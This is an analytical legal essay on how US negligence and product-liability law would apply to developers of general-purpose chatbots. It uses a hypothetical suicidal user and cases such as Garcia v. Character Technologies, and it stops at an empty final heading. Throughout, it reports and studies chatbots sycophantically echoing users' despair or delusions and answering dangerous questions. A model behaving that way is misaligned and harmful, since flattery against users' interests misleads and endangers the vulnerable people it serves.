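# What reasonable steps against foreseeable user harm would mean for a general-purpose model developer

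## Negligence law and how a language model is built and offered

Negligence is the part of tort law that makes people pay for injuries they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Tort law covers civil wrongs other than breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue, usually for money. In the United States, judges have made most negligence law, state by state, and it applies to new activities by default, even if no statute mentions them. It therefore already applies to companies that build general-purpose models, which are language models that people can use for many purposes the developer did not individually choose. What reasonable care requires of those companies is much less settled, and a hypothetical case helps to define the terms.

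Nora, a thirty-four-year-old bookkeeper, uses a chatbot for spreadsheet formulas and emails. After a separation she starts talking to it at night as well, and over six weeks her messages become more despairing. She writes that she can't sleep, that she is a burden to her sister, and that she has thought about ending her life. The chatbot gives her the number of a crisis line twice, but more often it agrees with her account of things, warmly and at length. One evening she asks a factual question whose purpose is fairly clear from her earlier messages, and the chatbot answers it. That night she tries to kill herself. She survives with permanent injuries and sues the company that trained the model and runs the chatbot.

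To win in negligence, Nora has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm someone. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that everyone owes this duty by default where other people's bodies or property are at stake, and that a company owes it to anyone its activities foreseeably endanger, even without a contract. The law gives less protection against emotional and purely financial losses, so it matters that Nora's injuries are physical.

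Breach is conduct that falls below the standard of care. Under California's standard instruction, jurors compare the defendant's conduct with how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the same situation. For causation, Nora must show that the breach itself caused her injury, which is harder than showing that the chatbot did. If the company cut its safety testing short, she must still show that fuller testing would have led it to, for example, withhold the model or add a safeguard that would have helped her. Damage is the loss she suffered, such as medical bills, lost earnings or pain.

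All of this concerns the company's behaviour. The chatbot is not a legal person, and nobody has to work out what it "meant". Some scholars have worried that AI models are too opaque for this inquiry to work. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 defence of negligence as the main basis of developers' liability, Ramakrishnan replies that courts already judge carmakers by their policies, release decisions and fatality rates, and judge careless people without examining their brains. That seems right for breach. Opacity is more likely to weaken Nora's case on causation, where she has to say how the model would have behaved if the company had acted differently.

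### Fault and defect

Nora's lawyers would almost certainly plead strict product liability beside negligence. Here "strict" means that the maker of a defective product pays for the harm it causes however careful the maker was. Clune (2024), in *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations*, traces the idea to a 1944 opinion by Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court, who argued that manufacturers can best anticipate hazards and should answer for them without proof of negligence. His court came round to that view in the early 1960s. In 1965 the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers, judges and scholars whose "Restatements" of the common law many courts follow, put it into section 402A of its second Restatement of Torts. Under that section, reprinted in CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a seller is liable even if it "has exercised all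 possible care". (Whether a chatbot is a "product" at all remains unsettled, although a federal trial judge in Florida held in 2025 that one was.)

Everything then hangs on the word "defect". The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, whose 1998 volume on product liability replaced section 402A, divides defects into three kinds. The examples below come from Tobriner (1978), in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co*, a California Supreme Court opinion:

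- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, such as the one soda bottle in ten thousand that explodes.
- A design defect lies in the plans, so every unit has it. Tobriner's example is an earthmoving machine without rear-view mirrors. Under section 2(b) of the third Restatement, a design is defective when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out makes the product "not reasonably safe".
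- A failure to warn is a lack of reasonable instructions or warnings about a foreseeable risk, as with a telescope whose maker gave poor directions for attaching the sun filter.

Nora probably can't claim a manufacturing defect, though that would be her easiest claim because she would not need to describe a better design. The Texas Supreme Court threw out a $215,380 award against Ford in 2007 because the trial judge had not told jurors that the truck must deviate from its "specifications or planned output". Nora could argue that her chatbot did deviate, since the company surely never planned for it to deepen anyone's despair. But other users get the same model, and Ramakrishnan thinks a flaw shared by a whole product line should be treated as a design defect.

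*Barker* sets out the two tests courts use for a design defect. Ray Barker, filling in for the regular operator, was lifting lumber with a high-lift loader on sloping ground. The load seemed to tip, he jumped from the loader, and a falling piece of lumber hit him. His experts said the loader should have had stabilising arms, a roll bar and seat belts. The manufacturer's experts replied that he had used the loader on unsuitable terrain, that no competing loader with a similar reach had stabilising arms, and that seat belts would have trapped an operator who needed to get out.

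Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, which Tobriner calls "risk-benefit", it is defective if the dangers of its design outweigh the benefits. Jurors consider how grave and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what that design's cost and drawbacks would have been. In California a product can pass one test and fail the other, and according to the notes to the state's pattern instruction, in Justia's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability*, passing one is not a defence to a claim under the other.

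An ordinary user in Nora's position might well expect a chatbot that has just been told about suicidal thoughts to stop agreeing with them. The same user probably has no expectation about how it should treat a bland factual question three weeks later, and Tobriner himself quoted the point that consumers often have "no idea how safe the product could be made". California has since confined the consumer-expectations test to cases that lay jurors can decide without expert testimony. By Clune's count, only seven states still use the classic version of the test alone, while sixteen jurisdictions apply a risk-utility test and require the plaintiff to prove a reasonable alternative design.

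Under the risk-utility test, a strict liability claim differs little from a negligence claim over the same design. In either case, Nora's experts would testify that the company could have trained the model to stop echoing hopelessness, and about what that would have cost and what ordinary users would have lost. Tobriner acknowledged that such evidence resembles the evidence in a negligent design case. Clune reports that the drafters of the third Restatement freely admitted to moving back towards the Hand formula, the negligence test that compares the burden of a precaution with the probability and size of the loss. In a case about the Chevrolet Blazer, a California appeal court held that a jury could not find both that the design was free of defect and that General Motors was negligent in designing it.

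The remaining differences can still decide a case, though. In a California design-defect claim, once Nora shows that the design caused her injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, whereas in negligence the burden stays with her. Tobriner also let jurors use hindsight, so a company could take every precaution a prudent manufacturer would and still lose. The third Restatement narrows that gap by counting only foreseeable risks. Clune wants the consumer-expectations test to remain available everywhere because manufacturers tend to hold the evidence about alternative designs. Ramakrishnan is less worried about egregious cases, where the model's behaviour is itself strong evidence of carelessness. Nora's case is less clear, and who carries the burden of proof could well decide it.

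### Where the developer makes choices

In a strict liability case the jury evaluates the product, and in a negligence case it evaluates what the company did. These two inquiries lead to much the same result for a loader, but they can lead to different results for a language model because engineers design so little of it in the ordinary sense.

Work on a model starts with data and initial training, or pre-training. The developer gathers an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet and some of it written by other models, and chooses an architecture, the high-level structure of the model. The model's weights, the numbers that turn an input into an output, start out more or less random. An algorithm, rather than a person, then sets the weights. It repeatedly gives the model part of a sentence, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights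 slightly.

After initial training, a model can only continue text. Post-training, the next stage, shapes how it behaves towards users. Annotators write examples of good answers for it to imitate. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use annotators' judgements to train a separate reward model, which scores the main model's answers, and the main model learns to score higher. This is an obvious place to look for the source of the warm agreement Nora received. Ramakrishnan cites research on sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users against their interests or the facts) and on users' preference for it. Developers also train models on problems with checkable answers, mainly in mathematics and code. Much of the recent gain in ability comes from this training, but a conversation with someone in despair has no answer that can be checked in the same way.

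The developer puts instructions and filters around the finished model. A system prompt gives the model standing instructions for each conversation. A classifier automatically labels messages or conversations, for example as showing suicide risk.

Developers can also test a model with harm evaluations, which are repeatable tests that measure how often it gives a defined kind of harmful response, and with red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make it behave harmfully. Ramakrishnan notes that most of the evaluation work developers have published concerns catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that commitments to test for mental health risks came later. Someone at the company has to decide whether the results are good enough for release, and whether to start with a small group of trusted users.

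After release, the company can update the model, monitor conversations, direct users to crisis services, suspend accounts or withdraw the model. Some of this work can't wait for the next version, because the protections from training may weaken as a user continues to interact with the model.

A system prompt that told the model to please users above all would count fairly naturally as part of its design. Too little testing would not, and neither would a staffing failure, as when a classifier flags Nora's messages in the third week but no reviewer reads the flag. Ramakrishnan argues that asking jurors about "an alternative design" in such cases is likely to confuse them. Catherine Sharkey, perhaps the most prominent advocate of product liability for AI, has pointed out that a plaintiff can also cite developers' choices about data and testing in a product claim. But the plaintiff then has to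 turn a complaint about what people at the company failed to do into one about how the model might have been designed, while in negligence she can make the original complaint directly.

### What the developer controls after release

How many of these choices stay open depends on how the company offers the model. It may run the chatbot itself, supply the model to deployers (businesses that build their own products on it), or publish the weights for anyone to download. Deployers usually reach the model through an application programming interface (API), a channel for sending it text and getting replies.

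| | Developer runs the chatbot | Deployer uses the API | Developer publishes the weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System prompt | Developer writes it | Deployer can usually adapt it | Whoever runs the copy writes it |
| Monitoring | Developer can monitor conversations and act on them | Developer can monitor API traffic; deployer can monitor its own users | Developer sees nothing |
| Correcting a flaw | Developer can update the model | Developer can update the model | Developer can publish a new version, but old copies survive |
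| Withdrawal | Developer can suspend a user or the model | Developer can cut off the deployer | Impossible |

A company has the most control when it runs the chatbot itself, and that control extends beyond any single model. Ramakrishnan imagines a user who shows signs of suicidal intent to one of a company's models and a week later gets dangerous information from another on the same website. On this view, the question is whether the company could and should have noticed the signs and prevented any of its models from responding as the second one did, regardless of which model said what.

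When a deployer builds a product on the model, the deployer and the developer share control. If Nora had used a wellness app built on the model, the app's maker might have written the system prompt, and might even have fine-tuned (further trained) its own copy through the API. The developer could still watch for attempts to remove the safeguards through training, and shut off access.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can rely only on the precautions it took beforehand, and anyone with modest technical skill can remove the safeguards. Publication also has benefits, such as allowing independent safety research that isn't possible through an API. Product liability law covers only commercial sale or distribution, so it almost certainly doesn't apply to a developer that gives its weights away without a commercial motive. The general duty of reasonable care still applies unless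 a court makes an exception.

### One model, many uses

Lull's experts could argue that a high-lift loader is no substitute for a crane and that Barker had taken it onto the wrong ground. That argument was limited even for a loader, because Tobriner held that the trial judge was wrong to point jurors to the machine's "intended use" instead of its reasonably foreseeable use. But a loader has few foreseeable uses, and a chatbot company has no comparable argument. People use a general-purpose model as a tutor, adviser, companion and office tool, often all in one afternoon, so no single intended use determines what counts as safe performance. Ramakrishnan calls such models "polymathic and protean" because they work across many fields and can act as speakers, tools or agents, and treats this as the main reason why specialised liability rules fit them badly.

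The difficulty arises under both design tests. One of Ramakrishnan's examples is a question about the height of nearby tall buildings. A tourist planning photographs should get a straight answer, but Nora, in her sixth week, should not, solely because of what she has already told the chatbot. A consumer might expect only accuracy from a reference work but much more from a confidant, and Nora was using one chatbot as both. Under risk-utility, a filter that refused everyone would protect her but deny an answer to the tourist and many other people with innocent reasons to ask. A finer filter would have to read the conversation, which raises questions of error and cost.

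Ramakrishnan would rely on negligence because "reasonable care" adapts to what the developer was doing and whom it put at risk. But such a flexible standard gives developers little guidance in advance. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues wrote that it remained to be seen how courts would formulate a frontier developer's duty of care or decide whether a developer had breached it. A company choosing filters for Nora's chatbot has to guess whether a jury will compare it with a publisher of reference books or with a counsellor.

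## Whether a model developer owes users a duty of care

Whether a developer owes its users a duty of care is a question of law, so a judge decides it, often on a motion to dismiss, before either side has handed over any documents. A jury would compare Nora's chatbot company with a publisher or a counsellor only if the judge had first decided that the company owed her that duty. A developer that wins on this question may never have to explain its testing or staffing.

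The general rule favors Nora. Under section 7 of the third Restatement's volume on physical and emotional harm, a person whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes reasonable care. A court can make an exception, but only for a reason of principle or policy that applies to a whole class of cases. Florida's version of the rule comes from *McCain v. Florida Power Corp.* (1992). A power company had marked the area where it was safe to dig, and there was evidence that Thomas McCain was inside that area when his trencher hit an electric cable. The state's Supreme Court held that a duty arises "whenever a human endeavor creates a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others".

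However, people usually have no duty to protect others from a danger they didn't create, and courts have often applied this rule to suicide. Kenneth Nally killed himself in 1979 after pastors at his church had counselled him. His parents argued that the pastors should have referred him to a psychiatrist. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that the pastors had no such duty. It limited the duty to closer relationships, such as a hospital's with its patient, and worried that extending it would discourage people from offering informal help.

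A chatbot company can compare itself to the pastors, and the comparison is fair for part of Nora's complaint. If she says the company should have got help to her, she is asking for something like a rescue. But the general rule applies if she says that weeks of warm agreement deepened her despair, because she is then accusing the company of creating the danger.

### What the court decided in *Garcia*

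The leading decision on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. The defendants moved to dismiss, so Judge Anne Conway had to take the facts in the complaint as true.

According to the complaint, Sewell was fourteen when he downloaded Character.AI in April 2023. The app, then rated for ages twelve and over, let users message invented "Characters". Sewell talked mostly to Characters based on *Game of Thrones*, which sent him messages declaring love for him and describing kissing him. He withdrew from his family and left his basketball team. A therapist who didn't know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. In February 2024 his parents took his phone away. Five days later he found it, asked a Character what it would say if he could "come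 home right now", received an encouraging answer, and killed himself.

The defendants argued that they had no special relationship with Sewell and so no duty to prevent his suicide. Conway saw some merit in this argument, because in Florida such a duty depends on custody or control of the person, and Garcia had cited no authority that treated control of an app as equivalent. But Conway found a duty under *McCain*, writing that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and were in a position to control that risk. She relied on allegations that they knew of the dangers, some of which Google employees had raised about an earlier model.

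This reasoning doesn't depend on Sewell's age or on the romantic role-play, so Nora could use it too. But it is very brief, and Conway didn't explain why a duty based on releasing an app should be exempt from Florida's limits on liability for suicide. An appeals court might well want an explanation. The developer of a general-purpose model would also argue that it never intended to build a companion.

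### Services, products and ideas

Character Technologies also argued that its app was a service. Strict product liability applies only to products, and the examples in section 402A are all tangible, such as a car, a water heater and a chair. OpenAI makes a similar argument about ChatGPT, which it calls a "software-based service" in court filings, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

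A related objection is that words and ideas aren't products, even if the object containing them is. The best-known authority is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide which wild mushrooms to eat, became critically ill and needed liver transplants. The federal appeals court for California and other western states refused to apply product liability to the book's contents. Other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, but the court distinguished them because charts are technical tools, like a compass. It considered the encyclopedia more like a book about how to use a compass.

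Conway accepted the general point about ideas, though without citing *Winter*, and then divided Garcia's claims. Some concerned what the Characters said about sex and suicide. Others concerned the design of the app, which didn't check ages, gave users no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and gave Characters human mannerisms such as stuttering. She held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects like these "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". A Florida state court had reasoned similarly about Lyft's app, which had allegedly distracted a driver. Courts elsewhere are split over social media. One California judge found Facebook more like a service, while a federal judge in the same state examined platforms feature by feature.

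The division works well for a missing age check but less well for a general-purpose model, whose main function is to produce words. Nora's complaint that the chatbot agreed with her too readily falls in between, because the tendency comes from training but shows up only in what the chatbot writes. Her complaint about one factual answer is much closer to the mushroom book.

None of this should defeat a negligence claim, since people who provide services also owe reasonable care. If a court accepted the "service" label, strict liability would not apply, but calling the label "dispositive", as one practitioner does in another National Law Review article, seems too strong. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* recounts that in March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in how they had designed their platforms. Courts still disagree, however, about whether a platform's features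 are products.

*Winter*'s other holding is a bigger obstacle because it did concern negligence. The court held that Putnam, the publisher, had no duty to check whether the book was accurate. But Putnam had neither written nor edited the book. A developer trains the system that composes the answer, can change that system after release, and is answering one reader whose earlier messages it may hold. A duty to verify everything a model writes would be as unmanageable as the duty the court refused to put on publishers, but *Winter* gives less reason to reject a much narrower duty to take care over recognisably dangerous kinds of answer.

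Legislatures can settle the product question. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive lists software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A pending New Jersey bill would class chatbots as consumer products and make providers liable even if they had taken all reasonable care, according to Giella (2026) in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*.

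### Speech

The defendants' broadest argument in *Garcia* was that the First Amendment barred every claim, because users have a right to receive the Characters' output. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, comparing it to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a law on behalf of young male customers. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech.

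The defendants had compared Characters to people in video games and to users of social media, both of which involve protected expression. Conway replied that they hadn't explained how a chatbot resembled either. She drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett about content moderation. Barrett reasoned that if a platform's owners write an algorithm to remove posts that take a certain position, the algorithm carries out their expressive choice. If they instead use a language model to remove whatever it classifies as "hateful", it is less clear that any human has made the choice. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the second case.

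This may be the least secure part of her ruling. Users do get ideas from chatbots, and a company that writes a system prompt and trains a model to respond in a particular manner has made some expressive choices. A higher court could also decide that a listener's right doesn't depend on who or what wrote the sentence.

Even if a court treated the output as speech, the developer could still be liable. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station had offered prizes to listeners who reached a travelling disc jockey first, and two teenagers racing to catch him forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The California Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the station. It held that the First Amendment doesn't excuse physical injury "merely because achieved by word, rather than act". Later courts have read the case narrowly. In 1988 a California appeal court rejected a claim that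 Ozzy Osbourne's songs had led a nineteen-year-old to kill himself, partly on First Amendment grounds and partly because the death wasn't foreseeable enough.

A chatbot seems to fall between the two. It doesn't usually urge users to do something dangerous, but it also doesn't send everyone the same content. Nora received her answer after six weeks of messages about her state of mind. The speech argument is stronger if her proposed precaution would stop other adults from getting lawful information than if it would apply only after a user had talked about suicide.

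### Section 230

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". Someone defamed in a Facebook post can therefore usually sue the person who wrote it but not Facebook. The defence applies only when someone else provided the information. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information, and a developer whose model composes a reply seems to fit that definition well.

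A developer could argue that the model recombines text that other people wrote, in answer to the user's prompt. That is fairly convincing when a chatbot reproduces a passage from a web page, but it is hard to see how it covers sympathetic messages that the chatbot composed itself over several weeks. Conway's order doesn't discuss Section 230. The practitioner in National Law Review considers the defence "highly unlikely" to succeed, and points out that plaintiffs suing social media companies have avoided it by basing their claims on design features, even though other people write the posts on those platforms.

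### The litigation since *Garcia*

In July 2025 Conway refused to certify her ruling for an early appeal. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed it. Other courts don't have to follow the decision, but they can if they find it persuasive.

In *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the San Francisco County Superior Court granted a petition to coordinate twelve suits against OpenAI from several California counties, which puts them before one judge. The families and users who asked for coordination allege that OpenAI released ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing, and that its memory, human-like manner and sycophancy encouraged a harmful dependence. The order of 3 February 2026 doesn't address the merits, and it paused the cases until a coordinating judge took over. OpenAI had supported coordination, but two of the plaintiffs opposed it, including Matthew Raine,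 whose sixteen-year-old son had died. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents plaintiffs, announced three more San Francisco suits on 16 October.

The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg is suing OpenAI in federal court (*Lyons v. OpenAI*). Soelberg killed his eighty-three-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. His estate alleges that ChatGPT had for months confirmed his belief that she and others were plotting against him, and that OpenAI had rushed the model past its own safety procedures. OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss or pause the case because it overlapped with a separate suit by Adams's estate, which is among the coordinated cases. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026 (Daily Journal, 2026).

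Seeborg decided only that the federal case could proceed alongside the state one. In explaining why, he observed that the risk OpenAI knew or should have known about might differ between Soelberg's violence towards himself and his violence towards his mother, as Courthouse News reports in *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. A finding that OpenAI owed care to one of them might therefore not settle what it owed the other.

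OpenAI has also asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that ChatGPT isn't a product and that it isn't liable for a criminal's use of factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. The plaintiffs' argument that OpenAI should have warned someone raises the separate question of whether a developer has a duty to alert others.

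As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether OpenAI owes its users a duty of care or whether ChatGPT is a product. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* described families who were still finding out whether they could hold the company legally responsible.

### Distress and lost money

The general rule on physical risk doesn't help Nora much if she has no physical injury. Suppose she never harms herself, but after six weeks of the chatbot agreeing with her, she stops speaking to her sister, leaves her job, puts her savings into a business idea it praised, and develops panic attacks.

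When the only harm is emotional, courts typically ask whether the plaintiff was in immediate danger of bodily injury or saw a close relative suffer one. Some also allow claims where carelessness in a particular relationship is especially likely to cause serious distress, and Nora could argue that confiding in a chatbot is such a relationship. When the only harm is financial, there is no general duty of care, although some professionals, such as lawyers, owe one to their clients. Courts have feared that one careless act could otherwise lead to unlimited claims. The number of people who use chatbots will not ease that fear. The San Francisco plaintiffs themselves cite OpenAI's August 2025 figure of more than 700 million weekly users.

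Five of the eight suits in the original coordination motion were over deaths, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Because of the gap, the plaintiffs in the other three may have to show some physical injury or fit their losses into an exception.

Other torts cover parts of the gap. Defamation protects reputation, and in July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck sue Google over false accusations by its chatbot. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that the judge relied on ordinary defamation precedents and left the new questions about AI for later. Consumer-protection statutes can cover deception, and Garcia's claim under Florida's statute survived because Characters had allegedly insisted they were real people.

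Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress was the only one Conway dismissed outright. In Florida this tort requires outrageous conduct, which usually means offensive physical contact, and a chatbot can't make any. Garcia also hadn't been present when the messages arrived. Intent would be hard to show in most such cases, because a developer rarely means to torment or defraud a user and the law doesn't recognise the model as someone who could. A user might therefore have no claim against anyone when a model does something for which a person would have to pay damages or even go to prison.

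Ramakrishnan proposes to fill this space by enlarging the duty of care. Where a model causes emotional or economic injury by behaving in a way "closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing", the developer would owe the victim reasonable care to prevent it. The intentional torts and the criminal law would supply the list of wrongs. A judge would ask whether a person who had done what the model did would have committed, say, fraud or extortion. If so, the ordinary negligence questions would follow, and the user would still have to prove that the developer had been careless. (Ramakrishnan has a separate "malfunction doctrine" to make that proof easier.)

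One advantage of the proposal is that it addresses the fear of unlimited claims with a boundary courts already know how to draw. It covers a chatbot that threatens to publish a user's secrets, but not one that gives mediocre investment advice.

It would probably do little for Nora, though. Sycophancy is at the centre of many current complaints, but it doesn't closely resemble any serious human wrong. A friend who sincerely agreed with everything Nora said would be a bad friend but would not have committed a tort. Wrongs that depend on a state of mind are also hard to apply. Fraud requires a lie, and a court that had to decide whether the model "knew" Nora's business idea was hopeless would be back to the inquiry that negligence was supposed to avoid. Perhaps courts could rely on outward behaviour, such as a chatbot's claim to be a licensed therapist, which would make the duty workable but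 rather narrow.

### Two alternatives to negligence

Product liability wouldn't close this gap in the United States, because it too mainly covers injury to people and property. The European directive also covers "medically recognised damage to psychological health", which might include Nora's panic attacks but not her savings. Ramakrishnan objects that product liability is a poor fit for private access to a model and for a company's internal use of one, where there may be no sale to a consumer. Ramakrishnan also objects that the doctrine concentrates on consumers' interests. A general-purpose model can harm or benefit many people who never use it, and a negligence analysis can include both.

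Another possibility is vicarious liability, under which an employer pays for torts its employees commit at work, however carefully it hired and supervised them. If courts treated the chatbot like an employee, Nora could focus on what it wrote to her and wouldn't need to find out what happened during training.

But an employer is liable only if the employee has committed a tort, and a chatbot cannot commit one because it is not a legal person. A court would have to treat it as if it were, and then decide how careful it should have been. Ramakrishnan calls this the "baseline problem". The court might compare the chatbot with an ordinary person, a trained counsellor or another company's model, and would reach a different conclusion about the same conversation in each case. It is also unclear who the employer would be when one company trains the model and another gives it instructions.

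### People who use a deployer's product

That division of labour also complicates negligence and product liability. If Nora had used a wellness app built on the model, she might never have heard of the developer. The developer could still owe her a duty without a contract between them, but it would be harder to decide how much responsibility it bears for the app's failure.

The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida applied the product liability rule for component makers to Google. Under that rule, a supplier is liable if its component was itself defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participated in building the component into the finished product, and that integration made the product defective and caused the harm.

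Garcia alleged that Character.AI's founders had developed the underlying model while they were at Google, which had refused to release its own chatbot model in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. The founders left that year, and Google later supplied their company with cloud computing. In August 2024, Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's technology and hired the founders back. Conway held that the claim against Google would fail if Character Technologies had only used similar technology that Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and that the app couldn't have existed without Google's processors. Conway found those allegations sufficient for the claim to survive a motion to dismiss.

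Google rejected this account. Its spokesperson told Law360, in *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* (2025), that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it. The reliance on cloud computing looks questionable. A company that rents out processors doesn't normally shape the design of what runs on them, and Conway herself cited a case in which a supplier that designed car seats with Saturn hadn't participated enough. She also let Garcia argue that Google had aided and abetted the wrong, which requires actual knowledge of it. The evidence of that knowledge was Google's internal research on the dangers of its own model.

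A developer that sells access through an API is more clearly a component supplier than Google was, because the developer's model writes the app's replies. If that model tends to echo hopelessness in every app that uses it, the component is arguably defective. If the model behaves well in other apps but the wellness app's maker has written a system prompt telling it never to contradict a user, the maker seems to be at fault, unless the developer helped design the app.

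Under negligence law, both the developer and the deployer can owe Nora care, and what each should do depends largely on what it can do more easily than the other. In post-training, the developer can reduce the model's tendency to echo despair, which improves every app that uses the model. The deployer knows that its users come to it in distress, and perhaps how old they are. It is also better placed to notice a decline over six weeks, since the developer may not be able to tell which API requests come from the same person. A developer that knows it is supplying a wellness app can't plausibly say that it didn't expect distressed users, but it could reasonably leave some of the monitoring to the deployer after checking that the deployer was able to do it.

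The companies can agree by contract which of them will bear the cost of a claim. That agreement generally doesn't defeat a claim by an injured user who wasn't a party to it, and it is worth little if the deployer has no money. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *It's Time for Accountability*, 2026). Plaintiffs who expect a deployer to go bankrupt will be more likely to pursue the model's supplier.

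Fine-tuning moves some, but not all, of the responsibility to the deployer. If the wellness company trains its own copy of the model on transcripts in which a counsellor always agrees, the new flaw comes from the company's data. But when the training runs on the developer's servers, the developer can repeat its harm evaluations on the new copy before agreeing to host it. A developer that sells fine-tuning knowing it can weaken the model's safeguards has helped create a foreseeable risk.

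With open weights, the developer can do none of this after publication. Florida requires a defendant to be in a position to control the risk, and the better view is that the developer met this requirement because it had complete control when it decided to publish. Its duty would then apply to that decision and to the work that led up to it, though the developer might argue that it owes no duty because it can't control the model after publication. A court that valued open research highly enough could also make an exception. Without one, the developer would have to show that publishing was reasonable given that some of the people who downloaded the model would remove its safeguards and offer it to users like Nora.

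## When a harm to users counts as foreseeable

After an injury like Nora's, the company will almost always say that it couldn't have foreseen it. In a negligence case, this can be an argument about duty, breach, or which consequences the defendant has to pay for, and each has its own rules. Cardi, in *Purging Foreseeability* (2005), mentions a torts professor who thinks foreseeability might as well be called "strawberry shortcake", because judges use the word so loosely.

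### Duty, breach and the limits of liability

In many states, judges consider foreseeability when deciding whether a duty exists, as the judge did in *Garcia*. The third Restatement rejects this practice. Its drafters thought that a judge who finds no duty because the harm was unforeseeable is really deciding that the defendant wasn't careless, which is the jury's job (Zipursky, 2009, *Foreseeability in Breach, Duty, and Proximate Cause*). Iowa's Supreme Court adopted the Restatement's position in 2009, according to *The Impact of Delegating Foreseeability Analysis to the Finder of Fact* (2015). A developer sued in Iowa therefore can't end the case early by arguing that it owed no duty because the harm was unforeseeable, but it can still do so in other ways, such as by showing that no reasonable jury could find it careless.

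To decide breach, the jury weighs what section 3 of the Restatement calls the "foreseeable likelihood" and "foreseeable severity" of harm against the burden of precautions. Cardi's example is a driver who pulls onto the shoulder of a road to watch the sunset. That is probably reasonable on a straight, quiet country road but not on the Long Island Expressway at rush hour, where a collision is more likely and would probably be worse. The jury considers all the injuries the driver could have expected, whether or not they happened. Two companies that release equally untested chatbots are therefore equally careless, even if only one of them has a user like Nora and therefore someone to compensate.

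Foreseeability also limits which injuries a careless defendant is liable for. Most courts call this limit "proximate cause", and the third Restatement calls it "scope of liability". The injury must result from the risks that made the conduct careless. In the standard illustration, a father hands his child a loaded gun, and the child drops it on someone's foot. He was careless because the gun might go off, so he isn't liable for the injured foot. Suppose Nora had been so absorbed in one of the chatbot's flattering replies that she fell down the stairs. The company may have been careless about how its model treated people in despair, because they might attempt suicide. Its liability could therefore cover Nora's suicide attempt but not her fall.

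### The type of harm and the date of the decision

A harm counts as foreseeable if the developer should have foreseen its general nature, even if it couldn't have foreseen the specific injury. For example, a speeding driver who crashes into a living room has to pay for the furniture, even if no reasonable driver would have foreseen damage to a sofa. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) applies the same rule to AI systems, including those too unpredictable for their developers to foresee the specific harm. It is therefore a weak defense for a developer to say that it can't predict what its model will write.

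The type of harm does have to be foreseeable, though. In the *Wagon Mound* case of 1961, a ship's crew let furnace oil spill into Sydney Harbour. They should have foreseen that the oil would foul the docks, but not that it could burn on water. A spark from a welder's torch lit floating cotton, which ignited the oil, and the plaintiff's dock burned. The court held that the crew had been careless but that the defendant wasn't liable for the fire.

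Whether a harm counts as foreseeable therefore depends largely on how broadly a court describes the type of harm. "Harm to a user" would include almost every case, while "a man comes to believe that his mother is plotting against him and kills her" is too narrow to include many. A reasonable middle description might be "a chatbot agrees with a distressed user's distorted beliefs, and someone comes to physical harm", because it describes a failure that a developer can look for and try to correct. It would cover both suicide and violence that follows from a delusion. A developer could reply that these are different problems, and that knowing about one told it little about the other. Judge Seeborg's remark that Soelberg's violence towards himself and towards his mother might involve different risks gives that reply some support.

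The jury also has to judge the company on what it could have known when it acted. (California's design-defect claims are an exception, since *Barker* allows hindsight.) A developer acts each time it releases a model, updates it, or decides, if only by default, to keep it running. What the developer learns in October can't make its May release careless, but it can make leaving the model unchanged in November careless. Och warns companies in *Negligence & AI* (2026) that courts may treat a harm as unforeseeable one year and foreseeable the next.

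### Judging with hindsight

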